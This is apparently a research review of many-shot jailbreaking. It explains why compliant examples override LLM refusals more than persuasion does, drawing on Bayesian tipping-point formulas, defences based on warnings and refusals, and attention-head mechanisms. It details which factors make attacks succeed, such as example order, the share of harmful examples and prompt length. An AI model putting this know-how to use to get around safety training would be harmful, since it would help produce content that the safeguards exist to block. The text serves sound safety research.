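None of the seven principles is a reasoned argument, and the one with the largest effect resembles a demonstration. In the commitment condition, the model first answered an easier, related request, so its own compliant reply was in the prompt when it received the harder one. The average for the other six principles rises from about 34% to 46%, so persuasion still works without commitment, but the gain is 12 points instead of 16. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the effects depended heavily on the wording. The control in their published commitment example also has no earlier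 exchange, so the related chemistry in the first answer may have helped as much as the act of complying.

Longer conversations give more opportunities for persuasion. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that one frontier model could sometimes persuade another to write essays it would normally refuse, though results varied widely by topic and model.

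### Warnings and refusals as defences

Examples are not always stronger than words. Anil and colleagues found that a written warning defended Claude 2.0 better than examples of refusal did. They tested both defences against prompts with 205 harmful examples, using requests that involved deception. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 61% of the time.

For the first defence, they put 20 real refusals by Claude 2.0, with the requests that had prompted them, ahead of the harmful examples. The attack's success rate fell only to 54%. For the second, they warned the model before the harmful examples, and again after the final question, that the question might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse. This cut the success rate to 2%, and the pattern was similar for shorter attacks.

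The refusals were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Harmful examples outnumbered them by about ten to one and came between them and the final question, while part of the warning came right after that question. Dai and Patel's results on Gemma-4-31B suggest that position alone can matter a great deal, since the same mixture of examples had a much larger effect when the harmful ones came last. Anil and colleagues didn't test refusals at the end of the prompt. They considered adding more refusals as the attack grew, but judged it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack.

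The warning may also have had an advantage over an argument for compliance, because it agreed with Claude's safety training and an attacker's argument opposes that training. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar asymmetry when it kept following instructions that agreed with its training and stopped following the others. If this explains the warning's success, the effect of words depends heavily on what is being requested, and that success is weak evidence of how well a plea for a harmful answer would work. The warning could have drawbacks, such as more refusals of harmless requests, but Anil and colleagues left these for later work.

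Examples can even weaken a safety message in the prompt. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined examples with two kinds of safety message and tested them against six attacks. When the message gave the model the role of a safe assistant, adding examples raised the share of safe replies by an average of 2.0 percentage points. When the message gave the model the task of writing safe replies, examples lowered the share by an average of 6.6 points, and by 21.2 points in the worst case. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples reinforce the role but draw the model's attention away from the task.

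### What a fair test would hold equal

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between attack success rates are meaningless because the rates measure different things. They liken the problem to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Two rates are comparable only if the attacks have the same kinds of target, the same conditions and the same definition of success. Researchers also have to combine repeated attempts in the same way, so a rate for the best of many tries can't be compared with a rate for a single try.

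A direct comparison of examples and arguments would use the same final requests, model version, judge and number of tries. The prompts should also be the same length, since Kim and colleagues found that length alone can change the success rate. This is hard to arrange for many-shot prompts because they can be very long. In the 2024 experiments, 205 examples took up nearly 70,000 tokens, and an argument of that length would be as long as a book. Researchers could pad a short argument with unrelated text, or compare one argument with one or two examples of the same length. They would also need to put similar effort into the examples and the arguments. Zeng and colleagues trained their rewriting model on 230 prompts that had already worked, whereas Anil and colleagues put their examples in random order.

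None of the studies meets all these conditions.

| Study | Same requests and model | Similar length | Same number of tries | Reasoned arguments | Examples of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, on HarmBench | Yes | No | Not matched | Mixed with other persuasion | 128 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly matched | Mixed with other persuasion | None |
| Meincke and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | Yes | None | One, in the commitment condition |
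| Camassa and Shiller | Yes | No | Yes | None, only instructions | Up to 50, all harmless |

Of the four experiments, only the HarmBench experiment compares many examples with persuasion on harmful requests, and it covers a single model from 2023. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used the same requests and judges throughout and found persuasion more effective than fixed templates on two recent Claude models. However, only one of its six templates contained examples, and the published rate combines all six.

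## First explanation: examples count as evidence about how the assistant behaves

Knowing what kind of document you are reading makes the next word easier to predict. If an assistant has already answered fifty harmful requests in a transcript, it will probably answer the next one. According to the Bayesian explanation, examples override safety training because they are evidence about how the assistant behaves. Each example makes it more probable that the text comes from a compliant assistant, and the model's predictions shift roughly in line with Bayes' theorem.

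### The hidden concept

The mathematical version comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that a hidden "concept", such as the conventions of a short biography, lies behind each training document, and that the model has learned to predict such documents perfectly. Its prediction is then an average over all the concepts that could have produced the prompt:

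p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt).

In the paper's example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. Biographies often give a nationality after a name, so the model gives more weight to the concept of a biography, and "Polish" becomes the most likely next word.

The wrong concept's weight relative to the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Seeing n examples multiplies it by about e^(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example and is negative. If r were −0.5, ten examples would cut the relative weight to 0.7% of its starting value, and twenty would cut it to 0.005%.

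A list of examples is an unusual document, though. A biography might go from Einstein's nationality to his occupation, but not to Gandhi's nationality. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still becomes the most probable one as examples accumulate, provided that the information within each example outweighs the confusion caused by the jumps between them.

They then trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. The models failed to learn from examples when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. On this account, examples select a behaviour that the model has already learned. Compliance with harmful requests is probably one such behaviour, since many people in pretraining text answer questions that a chatbot would refuse.

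### What a long enough prompt can do

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied similar reasoning to safety training. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good.

P_bad is a component that behaves badly, P_good is one that behaves well, and w is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Safety training makes w small. The researchers proved that if w is above zero, some prompt brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's level. The prompt needs at most about

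(1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, where d is the least average evidence that a sentence from the bad component gives against the good one.

Because w appears inside a logarithm, making the bad component much rarer adds little to the length. If d is 2, reducing w from one in a million to one in a billion adds about three and a half sentences.

The theorem assumes that w is nonzero, which is easy to grant because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability. It also makes a more demanding assumption, that the model contains a component that keeps behaving badly after any prompt and that each new sentence keeps distinguishing this component from the good one. If safety training broke up the bad component, the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem is sometimes summarised as showing that a prompt can elicit anything a model is able to produce, which makes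 its assumptions sound weaker than they are.

The proof builds the prompt by sampling text from P_bad, so the prompt consists of the bad behaviour itself. The proof doesn't show that an argument would have the same effect.

Wolf and colleagues tried this construction on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a real bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the opposite of agreeableness and sampled text from the copy. The original model's behaviour turned negative after about three sentences of this text, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. A standard safety message at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. Claude 2.0 needed dozens of examples before it answered many harmful requests, so the three-sentence result for a personality trait isn't a good estimate for refusals.

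They also found that d was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for its pretrained version. From this they conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, so each sentence of it is stronger evidence about how the assistant behaves.

### A formula for the tipping point

Bigelow and colleagues turned the Bayesian account into a formula that predicts when a model will switch. Let c be the hypothesis that the assistant has some trait, such as psychopathy, and c′ the hypothesis that it does not. For a prompt x, Bayes' theorem gives the log odds as

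log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first term on the right is the prior, which they call b. It is negative for a trait that safety training suppresses.

The second term is the evidence from the examples. Every example in these prompts shows the answer that c predicts, so if each counted equally, N examples would contribute evidence proportional to N. But the many-shot power law suggests that later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore average a power-law loss, A/n^α, over the first N examples, which gives about A/(1 − α) · N^(−α). Multiplying the proportional evidence by this average gives γN^(1−α), where γ collects the constants.

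They add one more term for activation steering, a technique that changes a model's activations directly. The researchers compute the average difference between the activations for answers that show the trait and for answers that do not. They then add m times this difference at one layer while the model runs. If the model represents the trait along a single direction, this shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The full model is

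log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

and the probability of the trait-matching answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). (An earlier equation in the preprint has conflicting signs. This is the final version.)

The model tips when the log odds reach zero. Solving for N gives

N\* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

A larger α here means that additional examples count for less. This α is different from the exponent of the many-shot power law, although the derivation uses that law's form.

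To illustrate the curve with invented values, let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log odds are then √N − 6.

| Examples (N) | Log odds | Probability of the trait-matching answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 |

The first 16 examples raise the probability by 12 percentage points, and the next 48 raise it by 76. As with the power law, the sudden change appears only in the probability.

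Steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves the tipping point from 36 examples to 16. Either doubling the prior to −12 or halving γ moves it to 144, and raising α to 0.75 moves it to 1,296. A defence that only lowers the prior therefore delays the switch, while one that makes examples less informative could mean the switch takes more examples than any prompt can hold.

### How well the formula fits

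The main experiment used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would make a particular statement. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered forms of nihilism. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength across 33 values, with 100 randomly drawn prompts for each combination. They then fitted a, b, γ and α to the average probabilities.

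For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98. The predicted and measured tipping points correlated at 0.97 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers measured the 0.98 correlation on steering strengths they had held out, but they fitted the formula to data from every number of examples. The result therefore doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of a long prompt from a few short ones. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the curves all rise from near 0 to near 1.

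The three models in the main experiments have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In an appendix, the formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B equally well, although that model began to match the traits after only a few examples. The persona questions allow only "yes" or "no", and the theory covers only two concepts. The broadest task used three sentiment labels with their meanings switched, and the correlation there was 0.96. None of these tasks requires the model to write a harmful answer that it would normally refuse.

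Arora and colleagues ran a better test of forecasting on small models they had trained on artificial text from five sources in equal proportions. Their Bayesian formula recovered roughly equal priors, which matched the training data. When they fitted it to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. In their other results, the two formulas fitted real models about equally well.

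They also used the formula to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability of that behaviour still rose to its ceiling. In Bigelow and colleagues' terms, this resembles a more negative b with γ mostly unchanged. It would explain how a model can refuse a request made on its own but comply when the request follows many examples.

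Other training methods may change more than the prior. In the artificial setting, supervised fine-tuning on small amounts of data mainly changed the prior, while DPO also changed what the model knew about each source and made every formula fit worse. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance stayed low throughout Dai and Patel's tests. The model might have a very low prior or might learn little from each example, and its flat compliance curve is consistent with both.

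### Mixed examples

If harmful examples are evidence for a compliant assistant, safe ones should count against it. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, put this into a formula for models that accept images as well as text. With k examples, of which a share r are harmful,

log odds = b + k · [r·h − (1 − r)·s],

where h is the average evidence from a harmful example and s is the average evidence against compliance from a safe one. "Posterior reweighting" is their name for the resulting shift between a safe and a harmful mode.

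The formula implies that adding examples can raise or lower compliance. If h and s are equal, the examples raise compliance only when more than half of them are harmful. Dai and Patel's results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this well, since 64 examples lowered compliance when 16 were harmful and raised it when 48 were.

Zhang and colleagues found that attack success rose with both the number and the share of harmful examples on all seven models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5. But their examples also contained adversarial alterations to the images or text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of plain demonstrations.

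Other results fit this explanation less well. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones, so it is hard to treat the harmless ones as evidence against compliance. The formula also ignores the order of the examples, yet Gemma-4-31B complied far more often when the harmful ones came last. Giving later examples more weight would account for that result, but it would add another constant to fit.

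### What this implies for arguments

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) describes the assistant as a character whose replies the model predicts. It analyses each training example in terms of what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Applying the same analysis to a prompt suggests why examples might have an advantage over arguments, although this is an inference and not a result from the paper.

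An assistant that refuses harmful requests would rarely comply with one, so a transcript in which the assistant complies many times is strong evidence of a different kind of assistant. A plea appears in the user's turn, and an honest user or an attacker could just as easily send it to either kind of assistant, so it provides little evidence about which kind is replying.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose the odds of a compliant assistant start at 1 to 100,000, and such an assistant is three times as likely as a refusing one to produce each compliant turn. If the turns count as independent evidence, eleven of them raise the odds to nearly 2 to 1. If a plea is only 1.1 times as likely to appear before a compliant assistant as before a refusing one, eleven pleas raise the odds to about 3 to 100,000.

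Arguments may be at a further disadvantage in real conversations. Wolf and colleagues proved, under somewhat stronger assumptions, that a model's own well-behaved replies increase the amount of text an attacker needs. When a user argues with a model and it refuses, the refusal becomes part of the prompt and counts as evidence that the assistant is one that refuses. An attacker who invents the assistant's turns avoids this problem.

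There is some evidence that text in a character's voice shifts a model's predictions in this way. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), researchers had Llama-3.1-70B answer a question about the night sky as a pirate captain, a drill sergeant and other characters, then measured how improbable each answer was under the same model without the role-play instruction. The text became less surprising as the model read more of it. The paper calls its Bayesian interpretation speculative, and the model may simply have adapted to the writing style.

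The persuasion results from Meincke and colleagues also partly fit the Bayesian account. Their most effective technique put one of the model's own compliant replies in the prompt. But their other techniques also raised compliance, and Zeng and colleagues had considerable success without any examples, so the account must give some role to the user's words.

An argument may change what compliance would reveal about the assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss a parallel case in training. Teaching a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly elsewhere, but not if the training examples include explicit requests for insecure code. They interpret the requested code as evidence that the model is following instructions rather than being malicious. A plea might similarly make a dangerous request look like one that a well-behaved assistant would answer.

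The same reasoning could explain why a written warning protected Claude 2.0 so well. The warning raised the possibility of a trick, which may have made the examples poor evidence about the assistant. But if distrust weakens examples, telling a model that earlier answers were scripted should weaken them greatly. Camassa and Shiller tried this and found no reliable average gain. An explanation that fits both strong and weak effects of words also risks predicting very little, unless researchers can measure in advance how much evidence a given sentence provides.

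### Whether the model is really inferring anything

A formula derived from Bayes' theorem can fit a model's behaviour even if the model does nothing resembling Bayesian inference. Other formulas fitted Arora and colleagues' results equally well, so they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. A model that changed as though it had been briefly retrained on the examples might produce the same curve.

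Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether in-context learning has a property that Bayesian inference must have. In their example, 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have finished. A model predicts the result for one of the remaining patients, either directly or after inventing results for others. The invented results add no information, so the two predictions should agree on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

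Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held for short runs of generated data, but in some longer runs the predictions drifted. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues defend a weaker claim in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025). They accept that reordering the same examples changes a model's predictions, which would not happen with an exact Bayesian learner if the order carried no information. They attribute this to how Transformers encode each token's position. Even so, the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian learner's than to those of a method that used only the observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

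This weaker claim may be enough for Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which describes averages over many random prompts. It is less useful to a developer defending against one carefully arranged prompt, because the attacker may choose an order of examples whose effect is far from average.

The steering experiments provide some evidence on this question from inside the model, because changing the activations moved the tipping point roughly as the formula predicted. However, the formula's central prediction is that the effects of steering and examples add in log odds, and a network that sums many contributions before converting them into probabilities might show that pattern without representing any hypothesis about the assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that two clusters described the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B better than one, three or four did, but prompts built from two kinds of example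 could produce two clusters under almost any theory.

More direct tests have begun. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) estimates a model's belief about its persona from its activations instead of its yes-or-no answers. But a pretrained model has no known prior to check the estimate against. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar tipping-point formula to models that learn the structure of a graph from their prompts, and examines whether they infer that structure or copy recent tokens. The same question applies to refusals, because a model that copied the assistant's latest turns would also comply more often after a run of harmful examples.

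## Second explanation: examples and instructions use different parts of the model

A model has to interpret an instruction, but it can follow examples by continuing their pattern. If different attention heads do these two jobs, safety training might change how the model handles requests without much changing how it handles examples. The training would then fully affect the model's response to an instruction or argument, but only partly affect its response to a run of examples.

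There is fairly good evidence that models use different attention heads for examples and instructions, though only on simple tasks. The evidence that safety training doesn't affect the heads for examples is much weaker.

### From copying words to carrying a task

The simplest known mechanism for continuing a pattern is the induction head, which works with another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace, and "Ada" appears again some paragraphs later.

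1. The earlier head has added to each token some information about the token just before it, so "Lovelace" carries a trace of "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head gives its highest scores to tokens that carry this trace.
3. It brings in information from "Lovelace", which makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that these heads form during a short window of training, when models also become better at using earlier text. But when a word reappeared and was followed by a different word than the first time, models predicted the new word less well than they had before the heads formed.

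Induction heads alone can't explain many-shot jailbreaking, because the answer to a new request appears nowhere in the prompt. But some heads copy more than single tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words by meaning and contribute to tasks such as translation. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition problems whose answers were all one too high. The models first added correctly, then added one as they had learned to do from the examples, so in effect they copied an operation.

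Models can also compress a whole task into one reusable set of numbers, called a task vector. After a list such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the activations at the last arrow contain this vector, as *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) describes. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the preceding examples.

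Function vectors are a related idea, but researchers build them from the outputs of particular heads. The procedure in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* begins with prompts that demonstrate a task correctly, such as giving a word's opposite. For each head h, the researchers average its output at the last token over all these prompts and call the result ā_h. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task, and replace the output of one head with its average:

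effect of h = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output of h set to ā_h) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt).

A large effect means that this head alone can restore much of the information that the shuffling destroyed. The researchers average the effect over many tasks and prompts, take the heads with the largest averages, and add up their outputs for the task:

v = sum of ā_h over the top heads.

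In GPT-J, a model with 448 attention heads, they used the top 10. Adding v to the activations about a third of the way through the model made it perform the task with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, counting only questions that the models could answer after seeing ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like a list of word pairs. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers later computation and doesn't contain the answer.

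Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples each. Accuracy dropped sharply without the function-vector heads. Disabling induction heads but sparing the strongest function-vector heads left models with more than a billion parameters about as accurate as disabling random heads did. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but none had changed in the opposite direction.

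The result depends on how one measures learning from context. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads usually mattered more. To produce a harmful reply, a model must both take on a task and predict a long stretch of text, so either kind of head could contribute to many-shot jailbreaking.

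### A toy model of a many-shot prompt

Anil and colleagues derived a power law from averaging in a toy model that simplifies this mechanism to one attention head, which gives every example equal attention. An induction head continuing a repeated sequence is a special case of the mechanism.

The toy model offers a further reason for a power law. The attention that a head distributes always sums to 1, and some of it goes to a marker at the start of the prompt. If the marker gets w times as much attention as one example, then with n examples its share is

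w / (n + w).

With w = 1, the marker gets half of the attention when there is one example, a tenth when there are 9, and a hundredth when there are 99. Its influence falls roughly as 1/n, which again gives an exponent of −1.

The same arithmetic would apply to an instruction at the start of the prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, the instruction would get a smaller share as examples accumulated, which would be a simple explanation for why examples override it. But real heads are more selective. A short warning worked on Claude 2.0, and order had an effect on Gemma-4-31B. Neither result fits a head that treats every part of the prompt equally. Anil and colleagues didn't test the toy model against a real language model.

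### Different heads for examples and instructions

Davidson and colleagues extended the function-vector procedure from examples to instructions, which let them compare the heads behind each. They used 50 datasets of simple tasks, most with very short answers. Another language model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task.

An instruction has no example answers to shuffle, so they needed another kind of uninformative prompt. They tried strings of tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. The choice made little difference to which heads ranked highest, and they averaged the results. In the best models, adding the resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instructions nor examples.

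The researchers then took the top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and post-trained versions. The overlap is small but well above chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the heads were interchangeable by building two kinds of mixed vectors. The first used the heads found with instructions but recorded their activity on examples. The second used the heads found with examples but recorded their activity on instructions. Both worked less well than the matched vectors, though the loss was usually smaller for the first kind. The researchers infer that following an instruction draws on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful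 for instructions. When they used the lowest-scoring heads instead, accuracy was no higher than without a vector, so the asymmetry probably doesn't come from choosing arbitrary heads.

The effect of post-training is more relevant to safety. Examples produced useful vectors even in base models, whereas instruction vectors worked much better after post-training. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, but hardly changed with reinforcement learning. The instruction-only heads were several layers deeper than the example heads before post-training and at almost the same depth afterward. Post-training did not make the activity of the shared heads any more alike. Davidson and colleagues conclude that post-training seems to add another way of inferring a task without adapting the heads used for examples.

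This is the best available support for the idea that safety training misses the examples, but it concerns post-training in general, not refusal specifically. When the researchers gave base models instruction vectors from their own post-trained versions, accuracy rose substantially in three models, but barely changed or fell slightly in the Llama-3.2 models. Those three could already carry out the tasks once they had the vector, but they seem to have lacked a reliable way to produce it from a written instruction.

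### Whether the tasks themselves are separate

Two sets of heads could still carry the same information. Davidson and colleagues tested this by adding the example vector and the instruction vector together. Adding both usually worked better than adding either alone, which might mean each contains something the other lacks. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger push in the same direction.

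A function vector also reflects the format of the prompts it was built from, not just the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built vectors for seven relations between words, such as opposites, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across the two formats, meaning they had almost nothing in common. In one test, they added a vector for opposites to Llama 3.1 70B as it processed the word "salty". The vector from open-ended prompts made "sweet" much more likely, but the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

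They then looked for heads whose activity depended on the relation and not on the format. In each of their four models, at most four of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads. Vectors built from the format-independent heads made "sweet" more likely whichever kind of prompt they came from, though their effects were generally weaker. A model might therefore represent the same task for examples and instructions in heads that the function-vector method doesn't select.

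The change of format doesn't account for the results of Davidson and colleagues. When Opiełka and colleagues transferred activity from open-ended prompts to multiple-choice ones, the same function-vector heads still had the largest effects, although the change of format altered the vectors. Switching from examples to instructions changed most of the heads involved.

Some evidence also suggests that the two kinds of vector are compatible. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, extracted task vectors from both instructions and examples in Idefics2, a model that accepts images and text. Averaging the two vectors worked well, and including the instruction reduced the number of examples the model needed. If the model had stored the task in unrelated ways, averaging would probably have damaged both vectors.

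### Heads that follow misleading examples

In a task such as naming capitals, the examples agree with what the model already knows. Jailbreaking is closer to a prompt whose examples contradict what the model would otherwise say. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied this kind of prompt in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave 11 models up to 40 examples from 14 text-classification datasets and swapped the labels consistently, for example by labeling every positive review as negative.

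The models adopted the wrong labels more often as examples accumulated. To see where this happened, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into a prediction, as though the model had stopped there. In the early layers, predictions were about equally accurate whether the examples were correct or incorrect. Their accuracy then diverged at what the paper calls "critical layers", which in GPT-J fell between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After that point, incorrect examples made the predictions steadily worse.

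Skipping the layers after the sixteenth therefore raised GPT-J's accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Disabling only the attention heads in those layers had nearly the same effect. With correct labels, accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make those labels more likely. They used a toy dataset to find five such heads in GPT-J, then disabled them and tested the model on the 14 real datasets. The gap in accuracy between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones shrank by 38.9% on average, while disabling five random heads barely reduced it. Because the five heads mattered on datasets other than the one used to find them, they probably copy labels in general. Most of the gap remained, however, and in GPT-NeoX disabling the late attention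 heads didn't help at all. The researchers also note that setting a head's output to zero can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the head's function.

A single bad example can mislead a model. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that models can't solve without examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for. Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct. In 81% of the cases where Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, it had used the rule from the corrupted example.

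This fits poorly with the simplest Bayesian explanation, which predicts that seven good examples should outweigh one bad one. It also conflicts with the idea of an attention head that gives every example equal weight.

Jiao and colleagues describe the conflict in two phases. In the early and middle layers, the activations contained both the correct rule and the corrupted one. The model settled on an answer only in the late layers. The researchers linked the early phase to "vulnerability heads", which focus on certain positions in the prompt and whose output changes greatly when the example there is corrupt. They linked the late phase to "susceptible heads", whose support for the correct rule drops when a corrupt example appears.

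They then disabled 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind. The table gives the largest relative improvement in accuracy on the arithmetic task with corrupted examples.

| Model | Without vulnerability heads | Without susceptible heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

The paper's headline gain of over 10% comes from the two smaller models. The gains are relative, so a 10% gain on an accuracy of 50% would be five percentage points. They also vary with the number of heads disabled. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling five vulnerability heads had no effect, while disabling eight produced the 11.1% gain. Still, disabling random heads always lowered accuracy, so the method finds heads that contribute to the errors, though these heads seem to account for only a modest part of the errors.

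### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for a similar conflict in models that had learned to refuse. They tested a jailbreak that relies on a model's tendency to continue a text on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only a few attention heads strongly affected whether the attack worked. The attack succeeded more often when the researchers disabled some of these heads, which they called safety heads, and less often when they disabled others, which they called continuation heads.

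The researchers then steered each model's predictions towards the effect of its safety heads and away from that of its continuation heads. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the attack's success rate fell from 26% to 11% for Llama and from 36% to 9% for Qwen. Steering with random heads reduced it only to 24% and 30%. Steering also made Qwen worse at following harmless instructions, but a copy trained to imitate the steered replies avoided almost all of this decline and kept the improvement in safety. Training can therefore shift the balance between continuing and refusing, at least for this attack.

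The safety heads served different functions in the two models. When asked to judge whether requests were harmful, Llama recognised 89.0% of the harmful ones with its safety heads intact and 51.5% with them disabled. Disabling Qwen's safety heads didn't change its recognition, and they seemed to control the refusal itself. A finding about one model's heads may therefore not apply to another model, even when the attack is the same.

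Deng and colleagues provide no evidence that continuation heads are the same heads that learn from examples, since their attack used none. They leave open whether the same competition underlies other kinds of attack. They also judged replies of at most 32 tokens, which may be too short to show whether a model would go on to give a full harmful answer.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) provides related evidence that a model can detect harm and still comply. Safety features in the middle layers remained substantially active even when attacks prevented a refusal. Similarly, Halawi and colleagues found that the middle layers supported better answers than the model eventually gave. With harmful examples, however, the harm signal itself may weaken, since Chen and colleagues found that activations came to resemble those for harmless requests.

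### Does safety training miss the examples?

The explanation requires that examples of compliance work through different heads from arguments, that safety training leave the examples' heads largely unchanged, and that those heads be able to overcome a refusal. The results of Davidson and colleagues support only a simpler version of the first claim, because their instructions were short descriptions of harmless tasks, such as naming a capital. An argument for a harmful answer is longer and conflicts with the model's training, and nobody has shown that it works through the same heads as those instructions.

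Even if a separate set of heads processes the examples, a many-shot prompt still ends with the harmful request, and the heads that recognise harm can process it just as they would if it had arrived alone. To prevent a refusal, the examples would have to weaken that recognition or outweigh it later on. Both are possible, but either would mean that the examples and the refusal interact somewhere in the model.

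Anil and colleagues found a sign of such interaction when they replaced the labels for the user and the assistant with unrelated words. They first measured the average difference in activations between the two real labels over 1,000 conversations. In 100 other conversations that used the new words, the activations at those words came to match those at the real labels within the first few turns. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, which is unusual in these conversations. The model had learned from the examples who was speaking, and it encoded this in the same direction that it uses for the real labels. If learning from examples can change a representation this central to a chat model, it isn't confined to parts of the model that safety training doesn't affect.

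Changing the labels in other ways, such as by translating them, shifted the intercept of the many-shot power law but left its slope about the same. The attack became slightly more effective, and Anil and colleagues suggest that the new labels may have been unlike anything in the safety training. If so, more varied training might close the gap, and the result wouldn't require a separate pathway.

Some behavioural results also suggest that training can change how a model responds to examples. DPO, a standard stage of post-training, stopped harmless demonstrations from making OLMo-3.1-32B more compliant, whichever heads were responsible for the effect. The effect of the written warning on Claude 2.0 shows that instructions can also counteract a long run of examples, so the two must influence the same decision.

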